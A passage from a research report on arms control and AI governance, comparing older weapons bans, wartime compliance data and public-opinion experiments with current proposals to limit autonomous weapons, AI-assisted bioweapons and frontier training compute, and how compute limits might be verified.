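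A simpler explanation works at least as well for lasers: states may have left out inspections because they saw little need for them. The protocol bans the use and transfer of these weapons but not their production, and a crew attacked with a laser can report it. "Own means" is also a loose description of how the mine ban works, since the independent researchers behind Landmine Monitor do much of the checking.

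The ratings concern the difference between military and civilian uses, but these bans depend on other distinctions. Protocol IV separates lasers designed to blind people from those that dazzle them, and both can be military weapons. The mine ban depends on what sets a mine off. The study's entry on firearms discusses peace settlements and export controls but leaves out the 1899 declaration on expanding bullets. A rifle may look clearly military, but a soldier's expanding bullet can look just like a hunter's, so a high rating for distinguishability does not mean that inspectors could easily enforce the ban.

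Vaynman and Volpe study obstacles to making agreements, and their ratings do not predict whether an agreement will survive a war. Blinding lasers and landmines fall in the same cell, but five countries have left the mine ban and no army is known to have used blinding lasers in war. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strictest inspections of these treaties, yet armies have broken the ban on gas more often than the ban on expanding bullets, which has no inspections.

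### A ban without verification

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the main exception to the pattern. Vaccine research and biological weapons research use similar methods and equipment, so outsiders struggle to tell them apart. The convention still bans both development and possession. Its negotiators left out verification because it would have required inspections that the Soviet Union would not accept.

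Vaynman and Volpe think the treaty was possible partly because the United States saw little military value in biological weapons and had already decided to give up its own. American officials also expected the Soviet Union to have little reason to cheat, but it invested heavily in a secret weapons programme that other countries found hard to detect. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that having no treaty might have been better.

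The case supports the view that low military value makes governments willing to sign a ban. It also shows that relying on low value alone is dangerous, because two governments may judge the same weapon differently. The Soviet Union broke the ban on making and keeping the weapons but is not known to have used them in war, so the failure of a possession ban does not prove that the taboo on use has failed too.

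How far the treaty contradicts the theory depends on how one rates biotechnology. Vaynman and Volpe rate it the same as chemical technology, with military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart, a narrow military role and wide civilian use. But they place chemicals in the cell where inspections are possible and biotechnology in the dead zone. They argue that the chemical industry was old, already used to government inspectors, and had few secrets left to protect, while biotechnology companies had valuable discoveries to guard. This is plausible, but they made the argument knowing how both sets of negotiations had turned out.

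The dates are also a problem. Vaynman and Volpe treat biotechnology as widely used from 1953, when scientists discovered the structure of DNA. But by their own account, its uses multiplied only after scientists learned to genetically modify living organisms in 1973, a year after states agreed on the convention. If biotechnology still had narrow civilian uses in 1972, the theory would have allowed for a treaty. The lack of inspections would then be the surprising part, and Soviet secrecy would explain it better than the commercial worries that came later.

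Those worries did matter in the next round of talks. Negotiators tried to add a verification protocol, but the effort collapsed in the early 2000s. By then, laboratories almost everywhere had equipment that could serve both purposes. The industry opposed inspections that might expose its research.

Governments are now trying again. A working group discussed compliance and verification, among other subjects, in August 2026, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). It then had five negotiating days left to finish its recommendations for a review conference in 2027. When the group met again on 7 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told it that the convention still offers no way to verify compliance, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports. If Coe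 and Vaynman are right, the proposals most likely to succeed would let inspectors confirm compliance while learning as little as possible about commercial research and defences against disease.

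## Wartime compliance data and opinion experiments

Research on monitoring helps explain which agreements states reach, but not how armies behave once a war begins. The political scientist James Morrow has measured wartime behaviour across most of the twentieth century, and his data allow a statistical test of reciprocity. Other researchers have tested stigma by asking the public which weapons they would accept.

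### How Morrow measured compliance

Morrow and Jo (2006) introduced the data in *Compliance with the Laws of War*, which covers wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. They divided each war into pairs of enemies that actually fought each other, then scored how each side treated the other on nine issues: bombing, ceasefires, chemical and biological weapons, civilians, cultural property, conduct at sea, prisoners, the wounded and declarations of war.

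Morrow (2009) explains the scoring in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, draft chapters of a later book. The team relied mainly on historians' accounts to judge how serious and frequent violations were, how clearly they broke the law, and whether the authorities had ordered them. It then used seriousness and frequency to place each side on a four-step scale from full compliance to noncompliance. French use of gas in the First World War, for example, started with a few minor violations, but France's score reflects the heavier and clearly illegal use that began at Verdun.

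The table lists the issues from the best average compliance record to the worst and gives the number of enemy pairs for each. It leaves out declarations of war, where an enemy cannot respond in kind.

| Issue | Pairs of enemies | At least one side broke the rules | Both sides broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 102 | 23 | 9 |
| Ceasefires | 34 | 21 | 15 |
| Conduct at sea | 50 | 38 | 16 |
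| Bombing | 80 | 60 | 27 |
| Cultural property | 33 | 32 | 29 |
| The wounded | 59 | 57 | 40 |
| Prisoners of war | 85 | 79 | 62 |
| Civilians | 90 | 88 | 79 |

In 14 of the 23 pairs with chemical or biological violations, only one side broke the rules. This fits the historical pattern in which most victims of gas could not retaliate with gas.

However, the scoring overstates compliance for chemical weapons. Morrow counted a side as fully compliant if specialist histories mentioned no use, and assumed that every state could have made such weapons. For bombing, by contrast, he left out sides that had no air force. Some of the 79 pairs without chemical or biological violations may therefore involve states that had no gas to use.

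### Why central control may help

Morrow explains the ranking by who can break each rule. Any armed soldier can shoot a prisoner, even against orders, but soldiers can't use gas until their commanders supply it. An army that suffers a gas attack can therefore be fairly sure the enemy's leaders allowed it. Those leaders can also stop further attacks if they fear retaliation.

After a massacre of prisoners, the victims' government may not know whether the enemy's leaders ordered it or a few soldiers acted alone. If the government retaliates for a massacre those leaders did not order, they may see this as a new violation and retaliate in turn. Restraint can then collapse even though both governments wanted to keep it.

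Central control also has a drawback, because a ban that depends on central decisions may hold completely for years and then fail on a large scale. Where governments ordered the violations, 58 per cent of the scores fell in the two worst categories, compared with 33 per cent where individuals acted on their own. In the nine pairs where both sides broke the chemical and biological rules, their average record was worse than on any other issue.

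Central control is not enough to make a limit last, either. Officers also decide where bombers and submarines attack, yet at least one side broke the rules on bombing and on conduct at sea in about three-quarters of the pairs. The military value of bombers and submarines is a likely reason, but Morrow's ranking cannot isolate its effect because the issues differ in several ways.

### Reciprocity and ratification

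Enemies usually behaved alike, with compliance scores no more than one step apart in 93 per cent of comparisons. The link between the two sides' behaviour remained when Morrow adjusted for each side's influence on the other and for how deadly the war was. The second adjustment matters because enemies could behave alike without reciprocity if some wars were more brutal than others.

Once one side had broken a rule, the other had about a 95 per cent chance of breaking it within a month. That figure includes minor violations, and the timing does not prove that the second side was deliberately retaliating. Morrow found little sign that armies answered a violation of one rule by breaking a different one. He regards this evidence as weak, but it fits the Second World War, when enemies bombed each other's cities without using gas.

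When both enemies had ratified the relevant treaty, the link between each side's conduct and the other's was 28 to 162 per cent stronger than in other cases. Morrow (2007) reported the same general pattern in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* and found that democracies complied more if they had ratified a treaty, while ratification had no effect on other governments. In the later draft, democracies that had not ratified had the worst record of all, partly because democracies carried out most of the major bombing campaigns and no treaty on bombing had taken effect.

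Bombing also distorts one of Morrow's simpler comparisons, which covers the four issues that leave the least room for individual violations. Both sides complied fully in 57 per cent of pairs where both had ratified the treaty, compared with 37 per cent where neither had. But all 80 bombing pairs count as unratified. Without them, the figure for unratified pairs rises to about 62 per cent, and the apparent benefit of ratification disappears. Morrow's main analysis adjusts for differences between issues and still finds that joint ratification deters violations, though not strongly.

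Governments also choose which treaties to ratify. Those that already intend to obey a rule have less reason to stay out, so restraint attributed to a treaty might have happened without it. In the best-known case of restraint, the United States did not use gas in the Second World War even though it had not ratified the Geneva Protocol.

The focus on pairs of enemies may leave out part of the explanation. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a statistical study of attacks on civilians, argues that warring states also obey the law when they expect outside powers to punish violations. The legal scholar Eric Posner notes in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy* that reciprocity also fails when a state would gain from breaking a rule even if its enemy broke it too. Landmines are an example.

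Morrow's finished book, *Order within Anarchy* (2014), still concludes that states have generally followed the chemical weapons treaties. But its data exclude civil wars and stop in 1991, so they don't cover Syria, the laser ban or the Mine Ban Treaty.

### Experiments on nuclear and chemical weapons

*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) used a survey experiment to test whether Americans hold a nuclear taboo. Respondents read about a strike, and the experiment varied how effective nuclear weapons would be compared with conventional ones.

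Support for nuclear use rose dramatically when nuclear weapons were better at destroying an important target. This military advantage should have made little difference if people considered nuclear use unthinkable. Those who still objected seemed mainly to fear a precedent that would lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies, which is closer to a concern about reciprocity than to moral disgust.

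In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans about a hypothetical war with Iran. A majority prioritized protecting US troops and achieving US war aims, even if this meant killing millions of foreign civilians with nuclear weapons.

Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that such scenarios lack real political stakes. They ran their own experiment before the 2016 presidential election, using Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons. Survey respondents also face none of the pressure a president would face from generals, allies and voters.

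The experiment Herzog reports also covered chemical weapons. In January 2023, 1,046 American adults judged imaginary strikes that varied in weapon type, effectiveness and expected civilian deaths. Civilian deaths mattered most. With deaths and effectiveness held equal, people preferred cyber attacks, followed by conventional strikes, cluster munitions, and chemical, biological and finally nuclear weapons. They often favored a strike with a more acceptable weapon over a more effective strike.

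This result need not conflict with *Atomic Aversion*, because people can dislike nuclear weapons more than any other kind and still support using them when they offer a large enough advantage. The evidence suggests that the stigma is real but weaker than an absolute moral rule. Herzog's ranking also shows that Americans who have never faced chemical weapons in war still strongly dislike them.

### Experiments on autonomous weapons

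*Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) found that Americans opposed autonomous weapons less when the weapons were more useful than the alternatives. *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) explains why the experiment tested scenarios that favoured the weapons. If even the promise of protecting American troops had not raised support, that would have been especially strong evidence of public opposition.

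In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested which objections mattered most. In June 2022, 999 Americans read about a UN-mandated force preparing to strike a suspected insurgent camp in Nigeria. They chose between a drone whose human pilot selected the target and an autonomous drone that selected its own target.

- Only 7 per cent chose the autonomous drone when the researchers gave no information about its accuracy.
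- When both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, the odds of choosing the autonomous one doubled, which implies support of roughly 13 per cent.
- When the autonomous drone was modestly less likely to make this mistake, the odds rose about tenfold again, which implies support of around 60 per cent.
- A larger advantage in accuracy produced no clear further increase, so many people still preferred the human pilot.

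Beliefs about accuracy therefore explain much of the opposition. A separate group of 300 Americans put the risk of misidentification at 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. Telling people that officers would be held responsible for unlawful deaths made no significant difference, although most people thought it harder to hold anyone accountable for an autonomous drone's mistakes.

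In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, now including Anja Dahlmann, report a later experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. People in all four countries responded similarly to information about targeting risks, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* Support for autonomous weapons was highest in China. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, which weakens the objection that earlier studies found support only because they described terrorists.

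Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue in *Morally opposed?* that how stable these attitudes are depends partly on whether people object to the weapon itself or to its likely results. Better technology could remove an objection about accuracy, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill.

### Polls on limits to AI

In an older Ipsos poll for Human Rights Watch, *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 61 per cent of 18,795 respondents opposed the use of "lethal autonomous weapons systems in war" and 22 per cent supported it. Opposition was 60 per cent in China and 52 per cent in the United States, but in India supporters outnumbered opponents by 50 to 37 per cent.

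*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports on a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". The least accepted use in every country was a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". Respondents accepted most other uses more readily, including finding targets for air strikes.

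The survey also gives campaigners reason for caution, because people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may see military AI as a strategic necessity.

Recent American polls also show concern about autonomous weapons. Morning Consult surveyed 2,200 adults in March 2026 for an advocacy group, which published the results as *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*. The poll took place during a public dispute in which the Pentagon barred Anthropic's AI model because the company refused to allow its use for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

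A month earlier, Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation asked 1,976 adults how concerned they were about "AI-controlled weapons that select and fire on targets" without human involvement. It concluded that voters of both parties wanted human control of AI.

Support for limits on weapons and surveillance does not show that people would support a cap on training compute or a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Questions about those proposals would need to mention their downsides, such as losing medical advances or falling behind a rival country, because the experiments on weapons suggest that such details can change many people's answers.

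### Comparing wartime conduct with public opinion

In both the wartime data and the experiments, restraint is usually conditional. Armies become less restrained when their enemies break the rules, and the public becomes more willing to use a disliked weapon when it works better. Gas also stands out in both. It has the best wartime compliance record in Morrow's data, and Americans find it less acceptable than conventional weapons that cause the same number of deaths.

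The two kinds of evidence agree less on the role of morality. In the experiments, people disliked certain weapons regardless of the results of using them. But Morrow argues that moral feeling did not restrain democracies on its own, because they did not behave well when they had not ratified a treaty. One explanation is that voters punish leaders mainly for breaking a clear promise. Another is that voters never found bombing as disgraceful as gas. An experiment could test the first by telling some respondents that their country had ratified a ban and others that it had not.

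Voters rarely decide which weapons an army uses, so similar experiments with serving officers and officials would be more informative, especially if some scenarios included an enemy that could retaliate with the same weapon.

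## Limits proposed for dangerous AI and what states have agreed

Whether a limit on AI can last depends on exactly what it forbids, but polls usually describe such limits in a single sentence. Four proposals are specific enough to compare with the older weapons bans: human control over nuclear launches, rules on autonomous weapons, a ban on releasing AI models that could help someone make biological weapons, and a cap on training compute.

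Some of the proposed limits would forbid using or possessing certain AI systems, as the weapons treaties do with weapons. A development limit would stop people from creating a system. A spread limit would stop anyone who doesn't already have the system from getting it, and a safety procedure would let developers go ahead if they took certain precautions.

### Human control over nuclear launches

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House summary. The statement does not define its terms or provide a way to check compliance. It is not legally binding, so either government could drop it without breaking a treaty.

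The wording rules out letting a computer make the final decision, but both countries can still use AI to detect incoming missiles, choose targets or advise a president who has only minutes to decide. In 2022, Britain, France and the United States had made a broader promise to keep humans in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons.

In December 2024 the US Congress made it policy, in its annual defence law, that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. A year later the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia voted against it. The American vote suggests that a government may accept human control as its own policy but not want other states to write the rule.

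### Autonomous weapons: the text of September 2026

A group of government experts chaired by the Netherlands worked on autonomous weapons under the CCW from 2024 to 2026. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes their mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The document they were drafting might therefore become a treaty or remain guidance.

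States first had to define lethal autonomous weapons. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from December, describes such a system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A system still meets this description if a person has set the general description of its targets, or if it only damages objects.

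The final text excludes attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out choose the specific target and the time. In a UN transcript, the chair explains that officers who pick out a particular enemy formation have chosen a specific group of targets. But if they name only a class of targets, such as tanks, and the weapon finds the individual tanks, the definition covers it.

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives the fullest account of its contents. Under the report, states should operate autonomous weapons under responsible human command and control, and people remain responsible for any attack. States should limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of an operation. Where feasible, they should be able to switch the weapons off. They should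 also guard against biased data and against operators trusting the machine too much.

These are mostly precautions, and they leave armies wide discretion. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that an earlier draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". "Responsible human command" sounds less demanding, since an officer who launches an autonomous weapon that finds its own targets is still in command of it.

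The ICRC objected that the experts had only restated general principles and had not agreed on what to prohibit. The ICRC (2026) wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and to limit the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature. It would also ban weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict. 日本時事新聞 reports that this last ban had broad support but that the final text omits it. The ICRC's proposal is the better one to compare with the older prohibitions because it would outlaw particular weapons.

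### Where the main military powers stand

On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted on a resolution calling on CCW members to begin negotiations. It passed by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The four powers whose participation matters most have taken different positions:

- **The United States** voted against. In a working paper that month's end had not yet seen, dated 4 November, it argued for a non-binding document, which states could apply at once and revise as technology changed. It said that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. In 2024 it had voted for a milder resolution on the subject.
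- **Russia** also voted against, and argues that existing law is enough.
- **China** abstained. It said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them. Its definition was narrow, covering only weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started.
- **India** voted against the first General Assembly resolution on these weapons in 2023 but was not among the five opponents in 2026. Lex International, a Geneva group that funds work on such policy questions, still listed it with the United States, Russia and Israel as a key opponent of negotiations, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

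Automated Decision Research, which monitors the talks for campaigners, counts 130 states that favour a binding instrument in general. By early September, 76 states had backed negotiations based on the experts' text, including 70 of the CCW's members, a majority.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Russia blocked the conference's opening session over the European Union's right to speak, according to Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, quoted in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). The delegates never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and spent the week in informal talks.

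Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. A more widely supported plan allowed until 2028. The United States proposed a first version of its non-binding document by the end of 2029.

Løvold, whose newsletter Lex International publishes, describes how the majority made concessions during the last night. The proposed protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". By about two in the morning, the text no longer included a promise of a treaty, but it still mentioned negotiation and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both references, and by half past three they had been removed.

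The experts must now write the instrument itself, a small advance on listing its elements. They will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report in 2028. Their report must recommend whether states should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. Since the group works by consensus, the United States or Russia can block that recommendation too.

Rauf thinks the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly willing to leave the CCW if it remains blocked. They could then copy the Oslo process, the separate negotiations that produced the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions. A majority could finish a treaty that way, as it did with landmines, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined.

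### A bar on releasing models that help with biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids biological weapons but does not mention software that might help someone make them. The proposed limit on such software has no official treaty text. A version precise enough to test would bar developers from releasing a model that could seriously help someone make or use a biological weapon, unless safeguards reliably prevent that help.

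At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including the Chinese company Zhipu AI, accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to state the level at which it would consider a model's risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The companies set these levels themselves and judge whether a model has reached them.

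In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would give people with basic technical training significant help with such weapons, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. Its policy allowed this because the promise restricts releases without adequate protection more than it restricts dangerous abilities. The difference matters most when anyone can download a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Users can then remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

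The European Union has gone further towards a legal rule. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks from the most powerful general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 explains how to comply and lists chemical and biological weapons among the risks. Companies that sign the code agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, though regulators can question that judgement.

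### A ceiling on training

The most detailed proposal for a ceiling comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. In November 2025 its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published a complete draft treaty. The United States and China would lead it and would be the first members of its executive council. The main provisions are:

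- **Training.** Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval and monitoring, and smaller projects need neither.
- **Chips.** Governments find the existing AI chips, move them into monitored facilities and track new ones. Outside those facilities, nobody may keep a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
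- **Research.** Governments restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify.
- **Spread and enforcement.** Members control exports of AI chips and of the equipment and materials for making them. They may impose sanctions on outsiders and, if necessary, disrupt a project to build superintelligence.

An H100 can perform roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 16 of them, the largest cluster allowed outside monitored facilities, can perform roughly 8 × 10¹⁵. At that rate, the cluster would reach the approval threshold of 10²² operations in about two weeks. It could hardly break the outright ban, because reaching 10²⁴ operations would take about four years.

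The ceiling is strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that two well-known open models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took four to five times as much training compute as the draft would allow. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train new ones on that scale. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses serious risks once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, ten times the draft's ceiling, and then imposes safety duties but allows training to continue.

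Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. Better algorithms also let developers train more capable models with the same compute, so a ceiling that is safe today may not be safe in a few years. The draft therefore restricts research as well and lets its members change the thresholds.

The draft acknowledges serious drawbacks. The world would give up some useful AI, the United States would lose its technological lead, and inspections might reveal secrets. The draft argues that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify accepting these drawbacks. A reader who thinks the risk is much smaller, or that safety research can keep up, therefore has good reason to reject it. No government has sponsored the draft, which acknowledged that the political will to adopt it did not yet exist.

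### The public appeals of 2025

The draft shows one way to meet a demand that many people had already made. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an appeal to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed within weeks, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

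The appeal sets no threshold. Its signatories could therefore agree on the goal and still disagree about which training projects to stop.

A month earlier, more than 200 prominent people had signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Hinton and Bengio signed it too, along with former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia. The appeal urged governments to agree on enforceable international limits by the end of 2026. The organisers gave examples of what these limits might cover, including AI control of nuclear launches, killing by autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, and systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction. As of early December 2026, governments had not concluded such an agreement.

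### What governments have accepted

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, not only AI that far surpasses people.

The accord's commitments are voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A company could do all of this and still train or release any model it liked. But the accord may produce information that a stricter rule would need, especially if auditors can report what they find to the government.

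China's proposal has more legal force but a different purpose. On 16 October 2026, China published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, software agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

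The draft limits exports from China but does not restrict what Chinese companies may build. It also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or published papers, and it offers simpler licensing for other open-source exports. China's commerce ministry says one of its aims is to prevent misuse. But users can most easily remove safeguards from models they can download, so lenient treatment of open-source releases makes the controls a weak protection against biological misuse.

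### Which proposals resemble weapons bans

The table sorts the proposals by what they would forbid.

| Limit | Form in December 2026 | What it forbids or would forbid | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear launches | Political statement by the United States and China | Letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons | Use ban |
| CCW experts' text on autonomous weapons | Non-binding; further talks until 2028 | Nothing that existing law allows | Safety procedure |
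| ICRC proposal on autonomous weapons | Proposal for a treaty | Autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably | Use ban, which negotiators could extend to possession |
| Bar on models that help with biological weapons | Voluntary company promises, with some support in EU law | Release without adequate safeguards | Spread limit |
| Draft agreement on superintelligence | Proposal without a government sponsor | Training above 10²⁴ operations, some research, and large chip clusters outside monitored facilities | Development limit, with limits on possession and spread |
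| White House Accord | Voluntary commitments | Nothing | Safety procedure |
| China's export controls | Draft rules, with advance registration in the meantime | Exporting listed technologies without permission | Spread limit |

The ICRC proposal is the closest in form to the older bans. Like the laser protocol, it would ban certain weapons but let armies use related technology for other purposes. It also resembles the Mine Ban Treaty, because an anti-personnel mine likewise attacks a person without anyone deciding to fire at that person.

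The nuclear statement is as short as a simple ban on use, but it restricts how a government makes a decision and does not remove any weapons. An enemy could not easily tell whether a person or a program had ordered a missile launch, whereas it can tell when gas has reached its trenches.

The draft on superintelligence has more in common with two other kinds of arms control. Its numerical ceilings are like those in the Washington Naval Treaty, and its monitored facilities and challenge inspections are like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the naval treaty did not restrict civilian shipping, and the chemical convention covers civilian plants mainly to check that they are not making weapons. The draft would forbid a civilian activity itself, including training a model that its developer intended only for medicine or teaching.

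## Whether limits on AI can be verified

At the end of their study of 24 technologies, Vaynman and Volpe predict that outsiders will struggle to tell military AI from civilian AI, because the evidence of a system's purpose lies deep in its code. They also expect AI to spread so widely through armies and economies that an inspector who examined one system would learn about many others. Military AI would then fall in what they call the "dead zone", where agreements almost always fail. They advise states to limit what others do with AI instead of what AI they have, because actions have visible effects. They acknowledge that states could then respond only after the damage.

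The forecast is an extrapolation, because the study left out components and enabling technologies, and Vaynman and Volpe describe AI as an enabling technology. The closest case they studied is cyber weapons, which states have not agreed to limit.

Some proposed limits also don't depend on telling military AI from civilian AI. A ceiling on training computation would apply to both a hospital's model and an army's, so an inspector would need to know how much computation a project used, whatever its purpose. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) applies Vaynman and Volpe's ideas to general-purpose models and finds that the difficulty varies with the stage of development. Data, algorithms and computing power all have military and civilian uses, but Hickey considers computing power the most promising to monitor.

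### Counting chips

Nuclear inspectors can sometimes use an instrument to tell whether a weapon is banned. The 1987 missile treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but permitted the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that no comparable measurement can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm.

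Supporters of compute limits propose measuring the hardware instead. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, along with large buildings, cooling and electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and that three firms make the memory the chips need. Because there are so few suppliers, inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to a registered data centre.

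Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner but located only 15 per cent of them in specific buildings. It looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments should be able to do better. Even so, an agreement would have to rely heavily on honest declarations at the start.

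Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as dangerous models need less computing power, the search for hidden chips will be the first part of verification to fail. Small sites look like ordinary buildings, and there are many more of them. They are more confident about chips that inspectors already watch, because inspectors could cut the power as a last resort. But they assess only what is technically possible, and switching off a data centre that hospitals and businesses depend on would be politically very hard.

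In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), a large group led from Oxford, judged that states could not yet verify rules on the work of data centres but could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they rated verification "very limited" today and only "limited" after the same effort. Both judgements rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can train models across many small sites and that algorithms improve quickly. The group therefore largely agrees with Vaynman and Volpe about weapons but disagrees with them about data centres.

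### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into four claims that an inspector would have to confirm:

- The developer did the work it declared.
- That work followed the rules.
- Known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- Nobody has a large hidden data centre.

Anyone trying to cheat would look for the weakest check, so verifying the first three claims very well would be of little use if inspectors could not confirm the fourth. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four claims.

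| Layer | What it observes | What exists | What states must still build or arrange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The code and data that a chip runs | Early versions, probably not secure against a determined state | Designs that rivals trust, in all leading chips |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Partial designs | Secure taps, and ways to compare the traffic with declared work |
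| Physical sensors | Power use, temperature and similar signs | Basic methods | Tamper-proof sensors, and trusted computers that repeat samples of declared work |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Established practice | Safe channels for employees, and limits on what they may disclose |
| Staff interviews | Whether employees' accounts agree | Established practice | Agreed limits on the questions |
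| National intelligence | Signs that a state gathers without its rival's help | Established practice | Ways for states with weaker agencies to rely on others' findings |

The technical layers could give the most detailed evidence but need the most work. One existing feature, confidential computing, is meant to let two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot evaluation with Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in Intel and AMD's confidential computing and related security technology. If existing chips proved too insecure, replacing four million of them could cost about $120 billion.

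The other layers need little new technology, and they benefit from the large number of people who work on a leading model. Google DeepMind listed 1,254 contributors to its Gemini models. A government would struggle to keep a violation secret among so many people, but it might limit the work to a small, trusted group, and automation could reduce the number of people needed.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated how long some of these tools would take to develop, assuming strong political support:

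- **Less than a year:** registering chips, visiting data centres to count them, and using satellite images.
- **Two to three years:** fitting existing chips with a separate secure processor inside a tamper-proof case.
- **Two to four years:** chips that report their own location.
- **Three to five years:** AI chips with equally secure monitoring built in.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that treaty proposals depend on technology that is not yet good enough, including meters on chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model.

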